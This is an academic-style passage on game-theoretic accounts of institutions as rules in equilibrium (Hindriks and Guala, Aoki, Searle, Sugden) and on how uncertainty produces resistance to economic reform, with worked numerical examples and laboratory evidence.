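Muthoo and Shepsle formally describe what it means to break a rule. They start with the tree of everything the players could physically do, and define an institution as a pruning that removes some of its branches. Breaking a rule means taking a removed branch, so it can't occur in a model that contains only the pruned tree. In 1890 the House's rules left only one way to establish whether enough members were present, counting those who answered to their names, but Reed used another. The description doesn't explain why people usually keep to the remaining branches, which still depends on what they expect to happen if they don't.

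Congress also tolerates smaller breaches without changing the rule. When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, the negotiators who reconcile them are supposed to stay within the range the versions set. If one chamber has voted for a farm subsidy of 10 and the other for 12, the negotiators are allowed to agree on 11 but not on 15. Shepsle points out that negotiators from farming areas might return with 15 anyway. Each chamber must then accept or reject the whole bill without amendment, and a member who successfully objects to the subsidy puts everything else in the bill at risk. The real limit is therefore the largest subsidy that a majority will accept to save the bill, which could be well above 12.

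Whether a study can safely take a rule as given depends on who the players are. A study of how candidates choose their policies can usually treat the method of counting votes as fixed, because the candidates don't do the counting. Treating a legislature's rules as fixed is much riskier in a study of its members, because they both follow the rules and decide what happens when someone breaks them.

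## Institutions as rules in equilibrium

The US Senate's printed rule alone would mislead a reader about the threshold for ending debate on a nomination, but someone who only watched the votes would not know what the senators had been arguing about. Several theorists therefore define an institution as an equilibrium that the players themselves represent as rules, or "rules in equilibrium" for short.

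The economist Masahiko Aoki developed one version, and Hindriks and Guala developed another that also incorporates the philosopher John Searle's theory of institutions. In a later restatement, Hindriks and Guala presented the two older approaches as complementary, because rules guide behaviour, while incentives and expectations lead people to follow them.

### The property game

The main example is a simple model of private property. People meet in random pairs, each pair at a piece of land that only one person can use. They fight if both try to use it, and the land goes to waste if neither does.

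| | B uses the land | B keeps off |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the land** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A keeps off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Keeping off is worth 1 whatever the other person does. Using the land is worth 2 if the other keeps off and 0 if not, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep off. As in the Hawk/Dove experiment described earlier, the game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises, and in each one person uses the land while the other keeps off.

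If A and B each toss a coin in private to decide whether to use the land, they fight a quarter of the time, waste the land a quarter of the time, and get 1 each on average, the same as if neither ever used it. If they instead toss a single coin that both can see, and A uses the land on heads and B on tails, they never fight or waste the land, and each averages 1.5.

The coin toss makes this a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in the 1970s. Suppose that a public signal ω occurs with probability p(ω), and let rᵢ(ω) be the move that player i's rule prescribes after that signal. The players' rules form a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative rule rᵢ′,

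Σ p(ω) uᵢ(rᵢ(ω), r₋ᵢ(ω)) ≥ Σ p(ω) uᵢ(rᵢ′(ω), r₋ᵢ(ω)),

where the sums run over all the signals and r₋ᵢ(ω) stands for the moves of everyone else. (In the general definition, each player may see only part of the signal.)

Hindriks and Guala use who came first as the signal instead of a coin. Their rule is "use the land if you came first, and otherwise keep off". If both follow it, the first to arrive gets 2 and the second gets 1. The first would get only 1 by keeping off, and the second would get 0 by starting a fight. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks apply the same idea to two herding peoples on opposite banks of a river. When the river dries up, cattle could graze on either side, but both peoples still treat the strip of sand as a border. Their signal is which side of the old riverbed a pasture is on.

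Guala and Hindriks then add the rule to the original game as a third strategy. With "first" as the signal, and an equal chance of arriving first, the larger game has these average payoffs:

| | B always uses | B never uses | B uses if first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A always uses** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| **A never uses** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 |
| **A uses if first** | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

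The bottom right cell is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. The two lopsided equilibria remain and produce the same total of 3, so the signal creates no more wealth than a custom under which B always gives way to A. But it lets the two take turns, which helps them coordinate when neither has a reason to always yield.

The turns need not be equal. If A lives nearer the land and arrives first four times out of five, A averages 1.8 and B averages 1.2. B still follows the rule, because whenever A is already there, B can only choose between 1 and 0.

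### Equilibria that are not institutions

Hindriks and Guala think that the concept of an equilibrium is too broad to define institutions. For example, mutual defection is an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but they deny that it is an institution. Each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, so neither has any reason to think about the other. Hindriks and Guala conclude that an institution must solve a coordination problem, in a game with more than one equilibrium.

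This condition counts against a careless definition more than against the main equilibrium theorists. Lewis already required that a convention have an alternative that people would have followed if others had followed it. The condition also does not rule out honest dealing between traders who are tempted to cheat, because their repeated game has many equilibria and a trader who refuses to deal with known cheats is responding to a signal, the partner's record.

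The next condition is correlation, which requires the players to tie their moves to some shared signal. Hindriks and Guala use it to exclude one of the two equilibria of the stag hunt. They argue that hunting the stag together can be an institution but hunting hares separately can't, because a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the other hunter does and can ignore him.

Their verdict on the hare hunters is less convincing. In the version of the game used earlier, a hunter hunts hares because he expects his partner to let him down, and he would have joined his partner if he had been sure of him. Similarly, villagers may keep out of a savings club because none of them expects the others to pay in. Staying out has a safe payoff, but someone who wanted to start a club would still have to change those expectations.

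The behavior of butterflies motivates the last condition. Male speckled wood butterflies patrol the patches of sunlight on a woodland floor, where they mate. When a male enters a patch that another occupies, the two skirmish briefly and the newcomer nearly always leaves. Biologists usually model this as the equilibrium of a game like the one above, with the same signal. Hindriks and Guala note similar patterns in swallowtails, baboons and lions. All of these patterns meet the first two conditions, but Hindriks and Guala hold that animals don't have institutions.

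Hindriks and Guala think a butterfly responds to who was there first because it evolved to, and that a group of butterflies can't try a different arrangement. People can switch to drawing lots or dividing the land by a river, because they form a picture of the situation and can attach different conduct to it. Hindriks and Guala therefore require that the players be able to represent the equilibrium in symbols, normally as a rule. They distinguish rules that an observer uses to summarise behaviour from rules that an agent uses to guide it. A biologist uses "the first male keeps the patch" to summarise what butterflies do, while a farmer uses much the same rule to guide her son when she tells him to stay off a field because the neighbours got there first.

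### Aoki's public representations

*Institutions as cognitive media between strategic interactions and individual beliefs* (Aoki, 2011) describes institutions as artefacts that mediate between how people interact and what each of them believes. People's separate choices produce a pattern of play, which a rule, name or document represents publicly in summary form. Much as in Greif's account of social rules, people then act on what this representation leads them to expect, which reproduces the pattern and so sustains the equilibrium.

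With a public summary, a family that moves to a farming district can ask who owns the field instead of watching dozens of encounters to find out who gives way to whom. The summary leaves out nearly everything about the encounters, such as what would happen if two neighbours both refused to give way, but it is enough for the newcomers to act on.

Aoki's definition of an institution shifted from a pattern of conduct to the words that represent it. Hindriks and Guala report that in 2007 Aoki defined an institution as a "self-sustaining, salient pattern of social interaction" which meaningful rules represent and which everyone knows and expects. Aoki (2015), in *Why is the equilibrium notion essential for a unified institutional theory?*, held that institutions should be linguistic representations (rules and ideas) that summarise the equilibrium and so make it part of the players' shared beliefs.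 Words that summarise no equilibrium fail both definitions, so the two agree on the cases that matter here.

In *Masahiko Aoki's Conception of Institutions*, Takizawa (2017) values this attention to how groups think, but doubts that the formal language of game theory, which Aoki kept, can fully describe it. The property game partly supports this doubt, because the model assumes that both players can recognise "who came first", which is much of what a public representation is supposed to achieve.

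### "X counts as Y in C"

Searle, whose theory starts from language, distinguishes regulative rules, which govern things people could do anyway, from constitutive rules, which make new things possible. Table manners regulate eating, but nobody could checkmate an opponent without the rules of chess. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in C". For example, certain printed notes (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). For Searle, an institution is a system of such rules.

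The Y term names what Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, calls a status function, which something can perform only because people collectively accept that it does. A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but people can use a banknote to buy bread only because they collectively accept it as money.

If Searle is right that institutions need constitutive rules, strategies like "use the land if you came first" can't amount to an institution, because they are regulative. Hindriks and Guala reply that a constitutive rule is only a regulative rule with a new word added. They split an ordinary rule about land into two rules linked by the word "property", such as "if you came first, the land is your property" and "if the land is your property, use it".

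| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Whoever occupies land first has the exclusive right to use it |
| Base rule (what it takes) | Land is the property of whoever occupies it first |
| Status rule (what it means) | The person whose property the land is has the exclusive right to use it |

The base rule and the status rule together make up a constitutive rule. Removing the word "property" and joining the two rules gives back the ordinary rule. Hindriks and Guala test the word against two standards that the logician Nuel Belnap set for definitions. People must be able to do without the word, and adding it must not let them derive anything in the old vocabulary that they could not derive before. "Property" meets both standards in this example, so people who accept the constitutive rule will behave just like people who accept the ordinary one.

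The word "property" is still useful because it reduces the number of rules needed. Suppose that there are five ways to acquire land, such as occupation, purchase and inheritance, and six consequences of having it, such as being able to fence it, sell it or sue a trespasser. Linking each way of acquiring land directly to each consequence takes 30 ordinary rules. With "property" in the middle, 11 rules are enough, because five base rules link the ways of acquiring land to property and six status rules link property to the consequences.

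The split also shows how the same institution can take different forms. Squirrel pelts were money in medieval Finland, and shells or metal discs have been money elsewhere. The status rule for money is the same in each case, and only the base rule differs. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Hindriks and Guala point out that it often amounts to multiple equilibria, because pelts, shells and metal discs are different solutions to the problem of what to accept in payment.

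### The exchange of 2015

The *Journal of Institutional Economics* published their article in 2015 with comments by six scholars. Hodgson, as described earlier, distinguished defining institutions from explaining them. Searle wrote the most hostile comment.

Searle argued that the reduction assumes what it is supposed to explain. Each player's strategy is an instruction to use the land if they came first and to keep off if they didn't. But an owner is free to leave the land unused. Hindriks and Guala's ordinary rule includes a *right* to use the land, which appears nowhere in the strategies they say it summarises. For Searle, rights, duties and permissions are the defining feature of institutions, because they give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want.

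He is correct about the strategies as written. An equilibrium theorist can partly answer him by defining the right in terms of how other people act. They keep off the land whether or not the owner is using it, and side with the owner against anyone who intrudes. The owner can then leave the field fallow without losing it. But this account still covers only what people do and expect of each other, and leaves out what they owe each other.

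Guala, in *The Normativity of Institutions*, argues that a theory of institutions doesn't have to explain normativity, because normativity isn't essential to institutions and has many sources, which no single theory is likely to cover. Guala also argues that the rules-in-equilibrium account can represent the effects of normativity, for example by including guilt in the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a lone defector got 3 and mutual cooperation gave each player 2. If players feel guilty about cheating someone who cooperates, and the guilt lowers their payoff by 2, a lone defector gets only 1. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, so the players face a coordination problem like the stag hunt. Including guilt in the payoffs represents its effect on behaviour but doesn't explain why the guilt is appropriate, which is what Searle wanted to know.

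Searle's other main argument was that a driver in the United States keeps right only because everyone else does, whereas someone who has made a promise must keep it even if most people break theirs. He concluded that equilibria have nothing to do with promising. Yet he also accepted Kant's point that the institution of promising would cease to exist if everybody always broke their promises. The institution therefore depends on how people behave, even if an individual's duty to keep a promise does not depend on what others do.

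He also doubted that private property could be an equilibrium when its distribution is so unjust that many people would be better off without it. But an equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by departing from it alone. A person who always arrives second in the property game can't gain that way, despite getting half as much as the other player. His historical example, the Homestead Act of 1862, is more awkward for Hindriks and Guala's model. Settlers gained title to public land by living on it and farming it for five years, but this rule of first possession came from a federal law, which people evaded on a large scale, rather than from encounters between settlers. An equilibrium account of the Act would have to include the land officers and courts, which the two-player game leaves out.

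Most of the economists responded more favorably. Aoki supported the unification, including the treatment of Searle's Y term. In *Conduct, Rules And The Origins Of Institutions*, Smith (2015) used stories about traffic to suggest how rules in equilibrium could evolve from elementary forms found everywhere. He connected this idea with Adam Smith's view that rule-following is the basis of human sociality.

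The game theorist Ken Binmore thought that Lewis's equilibrium theory was fundamental and that Nash equilibrium was still the right concept to use. Guala and Hindriks had argued that conventions can't be Nash equilibria of the original game, because the grazing game has two Nash equilibria but only one convention. But they define a correlated equilibrium of a game as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that includes the signal, as in the table with three strategies. Binmore can therefore keep Nash's concept as long as the signal is part of the game, so he and they disagree little in substance on this point.

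The most consequential objection came from Robert Sugden, whose work on conventions grew out of studies of animal conflict. In *On 'common-sense ontology'*, he saw no reason for a scientific theory to exclude butterflies merely because people wouldn't ordinarily say that butterflies have institutions. Chemists and biologists don't fit their categories to everyday speech. Following Hume, Sugden argued that if people and animals both settle disputes in favour of whoever was there first, one should look for a common explanation before assuming that the human case needs something more.

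Sugden's explanation uses two capacities that people share with many intelligent animals. They learn to repeat what has brought rewards in situations that seem similar, and they catch emotions such as fear and distress from one another. Because each individual is part of the others' surroundings, complex regularities can emerge without anyone reasoning about the group. Even if speckled wood butterflies can't invent a new equilibrium, species that learn from experience may be able to, and Sugden suggests songbirds' calls as a possible example. On this account, people often put their conventions into words, but the conventions don't depend on their doing so.

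Sugden has the stronger argument when the aim is to explain why regularities last. In the property game, the second to arrive stays away because a fight would be worse, and describing this behavior in a sentence doesn't change the calculation. Representation matters more for explaining how people came to have one arrangement rather than another, and how they change it. A songbird population may drift to a new call over generations, but the birds can't adopt one by agreement.

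### Following a rule and matching a regularity

The economist and philosopher Cyril Hédoin objects from the opposite side. He argues that following a rule takes more than behaving in a way that matches a regularity. The idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many different rules. Suppose that the first person to reach a field has always been the first to plough it as well. "The first to reach it keeps it" and "the first to plough it keeps it" then assign the field to the same person in every case so far. They assign it to different people when A reaches a field on Monday, goes home for a plough, and finds B ploughing it on Tuesday. Both have conformed to the regularity all their lives, and each now thinks that the other is breaking the rule.

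Such disagreements lower the average payoff in the property game. Let x be the share of encounters in which both people think the land is theirs, and suppose that each person is the agreed owner in half of the rest. Each then averages 1.5(1 − x), because every disputed encounter ends in a fight worth 0. If one encounter in ten is disputed, the average falls to 1.35. At one in three it falls to 1, which people could get by never using land. Beyond that point, someone who believes the land is hers should expect the other to contest it more often than not, so the rule is no longer an equilibrium.

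So players need a shared understanding of what the rule requires in new cases. Hindriks and Guala's condition of symbolic representation supplies only some of this. People who have the words "first to plough" can settle the question in advance, but the words also need interpreting, and somebody will eventually ask whether one furrow counts as ploughing. At some stage people have to apply the rule in the same way without a further rule to tell them how. Hédoin keeps the game-theoretic account but adds to it. In *The Beliefs-Rules-Equilibrium Account of Institutions*, Hédoin (2022) includes beliefs in the theory's name and argues that the theory can help philosophers decide what sort of things social kinds are.

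The theory also doesn't predict which signal people will use. Guala and Hindriks admit that the herders could have followed the rule "graze if sunny, don't graze if cloudy", with the other group doing the reverse, and that thousands of other signals would work as well. They explain the choice of signal by its salience. The old river stood out because it had separated the herds for years, and where nothing stands out, people can teach one another to notice something. But they grant that game theory can't predict what people will find salient, and leave that question to history, psychology and biology.

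Larue (2025), in *Against Guala and Hindriks' Functionalist Theory of Institutions*, treats this indeterminacy as a serious weakness. Larue reads Guala and Hindriks as explaining why institutions exist and persist by the benefits of cooperation they bring, and objects that the indeterminacy means the theory can predict little. The criticism is fair when applied to the choice of signal. If a river, the order of arrival and the weather would all have brought the same benefit as signals, the benefit can't explain why people settled on the river, but it can still help explain why they keep to some signal instead of fighting over every pasture.

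Others have recently questioned whether a theory of institutions should refer to people's minds. Stotts offers a purely behavioural account of organisations such as the National Science Foundation, the Yamaha Corporation and Major League Baseball, but does not extend it to social norms, laws or groups. This account would drop the representation condition for the institutions that seem to depend most on documents and job titles.

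### Dead letters and unspoken habits

A formal rule that nobody acts on is not an institution on the combined view, for the same reason as on the equilibrium view. The French trouser ban had symbols in plenty but described no strategy that women or police officers were following in 2009. (Hindriks's later theory is more lenient to rules that people feel some pull to obey but mostly break.)

As the Massachusetts speed limit showed, a formal rule can be part of an equilibrium that it doesn't describe accurately. Hindriks and Guala treat the posted limit as a signal of roughly what conduct to expect. The statute has the same role as the coin in the property game, and the institution is how drivers and police respond to the statute.

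The combined view differs from the equilibrium view over regularities that nobody has put into words. In many countries, people stand a fairly constant distance apart when they talk. Each adjusts to what others expect, and people step back from someone who stands too close, but most couldn't state the distance and have never heard of a rule about it. Under Aoki's 2007 definition, this isn't an institution, because there is no rule that everyone knows. Hindriks and Guala write that players must be *able* to represent the equilibrium, which the people in this example could quickly learn to do. Hindriks and Guala may have meant that players must actually represent it, because they also say that the players summarise the rules in symbols, but their argument from butterflies supports only the weaker condition.

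The representation doesn't have to be true in every respect. According to a review of Guala's *Understanding Institutions* (2016) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Guala holds that institutions depend causally on how people represent them, but that people may be wrong about their own institutions and have to investigate them like anything else. Shoppers may wrongly believe that the central bank will exchange their banknotes for gold, but the notes are still money if the shoppers are right about what the next person will accept.

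The combined view therefore requires more than mutual belief about conduct, though it doesn't require belief in the formal rule. Players in the property game must be more than 50% confident that others will respect the signal, and they must have some way of expressing what the signal tells them to do. The second requirement adds little to an explanation of why people conform, but it matters more when someone wants to change what they do. The Swedish government could move the whole country's traffic to the right in a day because every driver could state the old rule and understand the new one. It would have had much more trouble getting people to stand ten centimetres closer when they talk.

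## Uncertainty about what would replace an inefficient institution

Swedish drivers could give up the old rule of the road overnight because they all knew what would replace it, but people often don't know what would replace other institutions. An institution is inefficient if some feasible alternative could make everyone better off, if necessary after compensation. On the equilibrium view, an institution can last even when everybody knows it is inefficient, because abandoning one equilibrium does not determine which one follows. People who stop using a bad currency may settle on a better one, but they may also end up with barter.

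People may be unsure which equilibrium would replace an institution if they abandoned it, who would gain under the new one, or what further changes it would bring.

### Which equilibrium will follow

Suppose the present institution pays everyone 2. If people abandon it, they may settle on a better one that pays everyone 3, or they may fail to settle on anything and get 0. If the better one follows with probability p, leaving is worth 3p on average. Leaving therefore pays only if

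3p ≥ 2, that is, p ≥ 2/3.

Someone who puts the chance at 60% will want to keep the present institution, even though they agree with everyone else that it is the worse of the two. The required confidence is higher if people care more about avoiding ruin than about a further gain. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the condition is p√3 ≥ √2, so p must be at least about 0.82.

Whether people should leave an inefficient institution depends heavily on whether they can restore it. Suppose the payoffs arrive every period, the discount factor is 0.9, and a breakdown lasts one period before people restore the old institution. Staying is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Leaving is worth 30 if the better institution follows, and 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 if it doesn't. Leaving is then at least as good as staying if p is at least 1/6. But a behaviour-dependent institution can be hard to restore, because it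 rested on expectations that people lost when they abandoned it. A government can reprint the old banknotes, but shopkeepers who have just seen everyone drop them have less reason to expect others to accept them.

Countries fared very differently after central planning ended. According to Dani Rodrik's 1996 survey *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, output fell by an average of 5.5% a year in the first three years of Poland's transition, 14.7% in Russia's and 17.8% in Moldova's. In 1994 prices rose by 30% in Poland and 336% in Russia. Rodrik links the difference to how thoroughly governments reformed, though the countries also started from different positions, and part of the measured fall in output was not real. Someone deciding in 1989 whether to support the end of planning could not have known which of these outcomes their country would have.

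### Doubt about how a new rule will work

Even where there is no danger of breakdown, people may not be able to tell how a new rule would affect them. Shepsle used this point in 1986 to explain why legislators leave their own rules alone, even though a majority can change the procedure behind a structure-induced equilibrium. Without some such restraint, majorities could cycle among procedures instead of policies. A new rule that helps legislators pass today's bill will also apply to later bills, which they can't foresee. The political scientist Peter Hall describes Shepsle's explanation as a "wedge of uncertainty" in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective* (2010).

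For example, suppose that dropping a voting rule would gain a legislator 4 on today's bill. On each of the next ten bills, the change would gain her 1 if she is in the majority and cost her 2 if she is in the minority. If she expects to be in the majority with probability q each time, the change is worth

4 + 10[q − 2(1 − q)] = 30q − 16.

A legislator should support changing the rule only if q is at least 0.53. If she has no idea which side she will be on, she puts q at one half and expects to lose 1 overall from the change. She therefore keeps the rule, even though it blocks a bill she wants.

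The old rule in this example may well be a good one, since over the ten later bills a member in the minority gains more from it than a member in the majority loses. Shepsle's argument explains why rules are stable whether or not they are efficient, so the survival of a rule that legislators complain about is not evidence that they would be better off without it.

Hall adds that the amount of doubt can change with people's "instrumental beliefs" (their beliefs about which means lead to which ends) and their confidence in them. These beliefs commonly come from experts and from experience at home or abroad. Hall thinks experience gives people more confidence than theory does, and cites Alan Jacobs's finding that policymakers were drawn to pension reforms resembling schemes they already knew. In the example with payoffs of 2, 3 and 0, a neighbouring country's success might raise p from 0.6 to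 0.8. That would persuade people who care only about the average payoff, but not quite those whose utility is the square root of the payoff.

People who rely on experience favour familiar replacements over untried ones. Suppose a familiar reform has a 95% chance of working and yields 2.5 if it does, while an untried one has a 50% chance and yields 4. If both yield 0 when they fail, the familiar reform is worth 2.375 on average and the untried one only 2, the same as doing nothing. People reasonably choose the familiar reform, so they never find out whether the untried one would have worked.

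Experts can also make people confident without being right. Rodrik describes how many economists in the 1980s blamed developing countries' debt crises on a set of policies that included import tariffs and support for favoured industries. The World Bank passed this view on to governments, many of which then reformed all these policies together. Rodrik judges that the tariffs and industrial support did little to cause the crises.

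Different estimates of gains and losses can prevent a deal even when everyone is honest. Platteau (2009), in *The Causes of Institutional Inefficiency*, notes that people who expect to lose from a change may exaggerate their losses in good faith, and that those who expect to gain will then refuse to compensate them for the exaggerated amount. Suppose tenants expect a land reform to gain them 4 and cost their landlord 2, but the landlord expects to lose 6. They will pay him at most 4 and he won't accept less than 6, so the reform fails even if the tenants are right about both figures.

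### Who will gain

People may know which arrangement will follow, and that it will be better on the whole, but not how they personally will fare under it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this uncertainty can lead a majority to reject a reform that would benefit most people.

Rodrik's survey contains a simple version. In a country of 100 voters, a reform would raise the incomes of 51 people by 5 each and lower the incomes of the other 49 by 1 each, for a net gain of 255 − 49 = 206. If all the voters knew how they would fare, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. But only 49 people know that they will gain. The remaining 51 know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not who the two are. Each of the 51 therefore expects

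(2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51 ≈ −0.76

and votes no, so the reform fails by 51 votes to 49.

The voters in this example care only about their average payoff, so risk aversion does not explain their opposition, and nobody doubts the total gain. If the two hidden winners learned that they would gain, the reform would pass. If they did not, each winner would have to gain at least 24.5, instead of 5, before the uncertain voters supported it.

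The 1991 paper makes the same point with different figures. A reform would give 60% of people a gain of 0.2 and the other 40% a loss of 0.2. Before the reform, 60% of people are in the declining industry. A third of them would gain by moving to the growing one, but none of them knows which ones. Each therefore expects to lose about 0.067, so a majority expects to lose from the reform.

A promise of later compensation doesn't persuade the uncertain voters, even though the sure winners could afford to pay it. In the example with 100 voters, the 49 sure winners stand to gain 245, while the other 51 expect to lose only 39 between them. But the uncertain voters can foresee that once the reform is in place, there will be 51 winners, enough to keep it without paying anyone. The argument also depends on a procedure that counts votes equally, however much each voter stands to gain or lose. Fernandez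 and Rodrik note that if people could turn the strength of their interest into political influence at no cost, every reform with a net gain would go through.

Uncertainty can also lead a majority to pass a reform that a majority will later oppose. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, restated here for 100 voters, 30 people would gain 0.3 each from a reform and 70 would lose 0.067 each. Ten people know they will gain. The other 90 know that 20 of them will gain and 70 will lose, so each expects a gain of (20 × 0.3 − 70 × 0.067)/90 ≈ 0.015 and votes yes. Once the reform takes effect, the 70 losers find out who they are and vote to repeal it.

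| | Reform that most would like | Reform that most would dislike |
|---|---|---|
| People who would gain | 51 | 30 |
| People who would lose | 49 | 70 |
| People who know they would gain | 49 | 10 |
| What each of the others expects | −0.76 | +0.015 |
| First vote | Fails | Passes |
| What voters then learn | Nothing new | Who has gained and who has lost |
| Later vote | Fails again | Voters repeal it |

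Fernandez and Rodrik argue that there is a bias towards the status quo because people find out whether a reform is a mistake only by adopting it. The prospect of repeal adds to this bias. Workers have less reason to retrain for an industry that will shrink again after the next election, so they may vote against a temporary reform that they would have supported if it were permanent.

### Reforms that became popular afterwards

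Authoritarian governments in Taiwan and South Korea opened their economies to trade in the early 1960s, as did those in Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why businesses opposed the change beforehand and became its strongest defenders afterwards. We would expect this reversal if many owners did not know in advance that they would gain.

Other explanations fit the same pattern, though. Businesses may have underestimated the total gain, which the theory assumes they knew. The firms that defended the new policy also weren't necessarily the ones that had opposed the change, since firms that closed because of it could no longer object.

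Poland's government introduced sweeping market reforms on 1 January 1990. Jeffrey Sachs, who advised it, favoured acting before seeking agreement because "everyone will be against freeing prices until it has been done". According to the political scientist Adam Przeworski, public support was high until May 1990 and then declined, mainly because unemployment rose. Former communists won the 1993 parliamentary election, but by Rodrik's account they did not dare to undo the reforms. The reforms' survival fits the theory, but their declining popularity fits less well, since people who discovered that they had gained should have begun to support them.

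The theory also suggests that introducing a reform in stages may help. Rodrik cites a model by Shang-Jin Wei, based on China, in which voters accept a sequence of smaller reforms that they would have rejected as a package. A trial in one region might have a similar effect by showing people elsewhere who is likely to gain. In the country of 100 voters, the trial would need to identify only two such people.

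### When mistaken reforms last

Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, showed that the bias need not appear even in Fernandez and Rodrik's model. Their argument requires that if voters would have rejected a reform with full information, they stop supporting it once they have that information. But people adjust to a reform, which can give them a reason to keep it.

Suppose 100 workers each earn 10 per period in an old industry, for two periods. A trade reform would lower earnings there to 8 but let workers earn 12 in a new industry. Moving is free for 40 of the workers, while the other 60 would each have to pay 6 once. No worker learns their own moving cost until after the first vote.

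| | Two-period income without reform | Two-period income with reform |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who can move free | 20 | 24 |
| Worker who must pay 6 to move | 20 | 18 |

With the reform in place, even the workers who must pay 6 to move will do so, because moving leaves them with 18 and staying with only 16. A worker who doesn't know their own cost expects 0.4 × 24 + 0.6 × 18 = 20.4 from the reform. That is more than the 20 they would get without it, so everyone votes for the reform. With full information, the 60 workers who must pay would have voted against it. In the second period they don't vote for repeal, because they have already paid for the move and now get 12 with the reform, compared with 10 without it.

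Ciccone also built a model in which Fernandez and Rodrik's conclusion holds. Workers in this model differ in how productive they would be in the new industry, and can switch industries at no cost. The bias towards the status quo therefore depends on whether people can undo their adjustments. It should be weaker when a reform leads people to retrain, move house or build factories than when they could reverse their adjustments at little cost.

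### Votes in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory by having people vote on reforms for money. In *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, Cason and Mui (2005) made taking part in the decision costly, which gave each person a reason to leave the effort to others on the same side. Uncertainty about who would gain still made reform less frequent. People in both the majority and the minority participated less when the cost rose. Cason and Mui could not reconcile this drop in participation with the standard Nash equilibrium in which players randomise, but it was consistent with a model in which players sometimes make mistakes, but make costly ones less often.

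Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014), in *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, got a different result. They divided 320 people at the University of Bremen into groups of five. Everyone started with 240 points, and the reform would raise the group's total from 1,200 points to about 1,440. In half of the groups, it would leave three members with 366 points and two with 171. In the others, it would leave two members with 464 and three with 171.

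Some groups knew who would gain. In the others, the identity of one winner was hidden, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's examples. When three of the five members would gain, two knew that they would, and the other three knew only that one of them would. Those three would lose 4 points each on average, so voters who cared only about their own money should have blocked the reform. When two of the five would gain, the four uncertain members would gain about 4 points each on average. Every group voted twice, and only the result of the second vote counted for payment. There were 16 groups of each type.

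| Members who would gain | Did members know who would gain? | Groups that passed the reform in the first vote | Groups with the reform after the second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| Three of five | Not fully | 10 | 8 |
| Two of five | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Two of five | Not fully | 8 | 2 |

The theory predicted that none of the groups in the second row would pass the reform, but ten did. Paetzel and colleagues attribute this to voters' concern for others. Some people were likely to lose money from a reform but voted for it because it raised the group's total. Others were sure to gain but voted against a reform because it made the group less equal. The researchers concluded that there was no bias towards the status quo at the group level.

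However, generosity cost voters little. The expected loss of 4 points was worth 16 cents, while the reform raised the group's total by €9.60. In the experiment, an uncertain voter's expected loss was only about 6% of the loss they might actually suffer, compared with a third in Fernandez and Rodrik's own example. The results show that a mild concern for the group can outweigh a small expected loss, but people might vote differently with a month's wages at stake.

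The second votes fit the theory better. When most members turned out to have lost, seven of the eight groups that had passed the reform repealed it. When most members would have gained, none of the six groups that had rejected it changed their decision. Twelve groups ended with the popular reform under full information and eight did under uncertainty, which is the comparison most relevant to the bias. With only 16 groups of each type, a difference of that size could be chance, but the experiment can't rule out a real one.

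In an experiment by Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (*Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, 2020), people voted on the decision rule itself, choosing between rules that resembled government with and without checks and balances. They weakened the checks more often when gridlock would otherwise have blocked a reform. Citizens who give a real president more power risk ending up with a third arrangement that nobody chose, but participants did not face this risk because the experimenters had set both rules.

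### When nobody knows who will gain

Uncertainty can also make reform easier. If none of the 100 voters in Rodrik's example knew how they would fare, each would expect to gain 206/100 = 2.06 and they would all vote yes. The reform failed because 49 people knew they would gain and the others could infer that they would probably lose.

Complete uncertainty can also block harmful reforms. Suppose a reform would give 51 people a gain of 1 and cost the other 49 people 5 each. With full information it would pass by 51 votes to 49, although the losses exceed the gains by 194. If nobody knew who would gain, each voter would expect to lose 1.94 and they would reject it unanimously. Ciccone points out that when voters know only how many people will gain or lose, and how much, they pass exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed their total losses. (This assumes, like the rest of the argument, that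 they care only about the average payoff.)

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a similar argument about constitutions in 1962. People choosing a general, long-lasting rule can't foresee when it will help or hurt them, so they have a reason to choose one that works well for a typical member of the group. A legislature can create some of this uncertainty by having a new rule take effect only after the next two elections, when today's majority may be in the minority.

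Shepsle's uncertainty also cannot explain by itself why legislators keep a bad rule. The legislator who expected to be in the majority half of the time kept the old rule because, under the new one, she would have lost 2 in the minority and gained only 1 in the majority. If she instead stood to lose 1 and gain 2, the change would be worth 4 + 10(0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) = 9 to her, and she would support it. Not knowing which side she will be on leads her to choose the rule that is better on average, so she would keep a bad rule only for some further reason, such as a dislike of risk or doubt about how the new rule would work.

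Uncertainty about one's own future place in society doesn't help when people fear a breakdown. If the present institution gives everyone a payoff of 2 and a breakdown would leave everyone with 0, people already share the same position, so this uncertainty would not make the better institution more likely to follow.

An agreement made under uncertainty also has to last after the uncertainty ends. Farmers may agree before sowing to share their harvests equally, since none of them knows whose crop will fail. In autumn, those with good crops know they would do better that year by refusing to share. As on Carmona's island, whether they share depends on how the others will treat anyone who refuses in the years that follow.

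### What further changes it will bring

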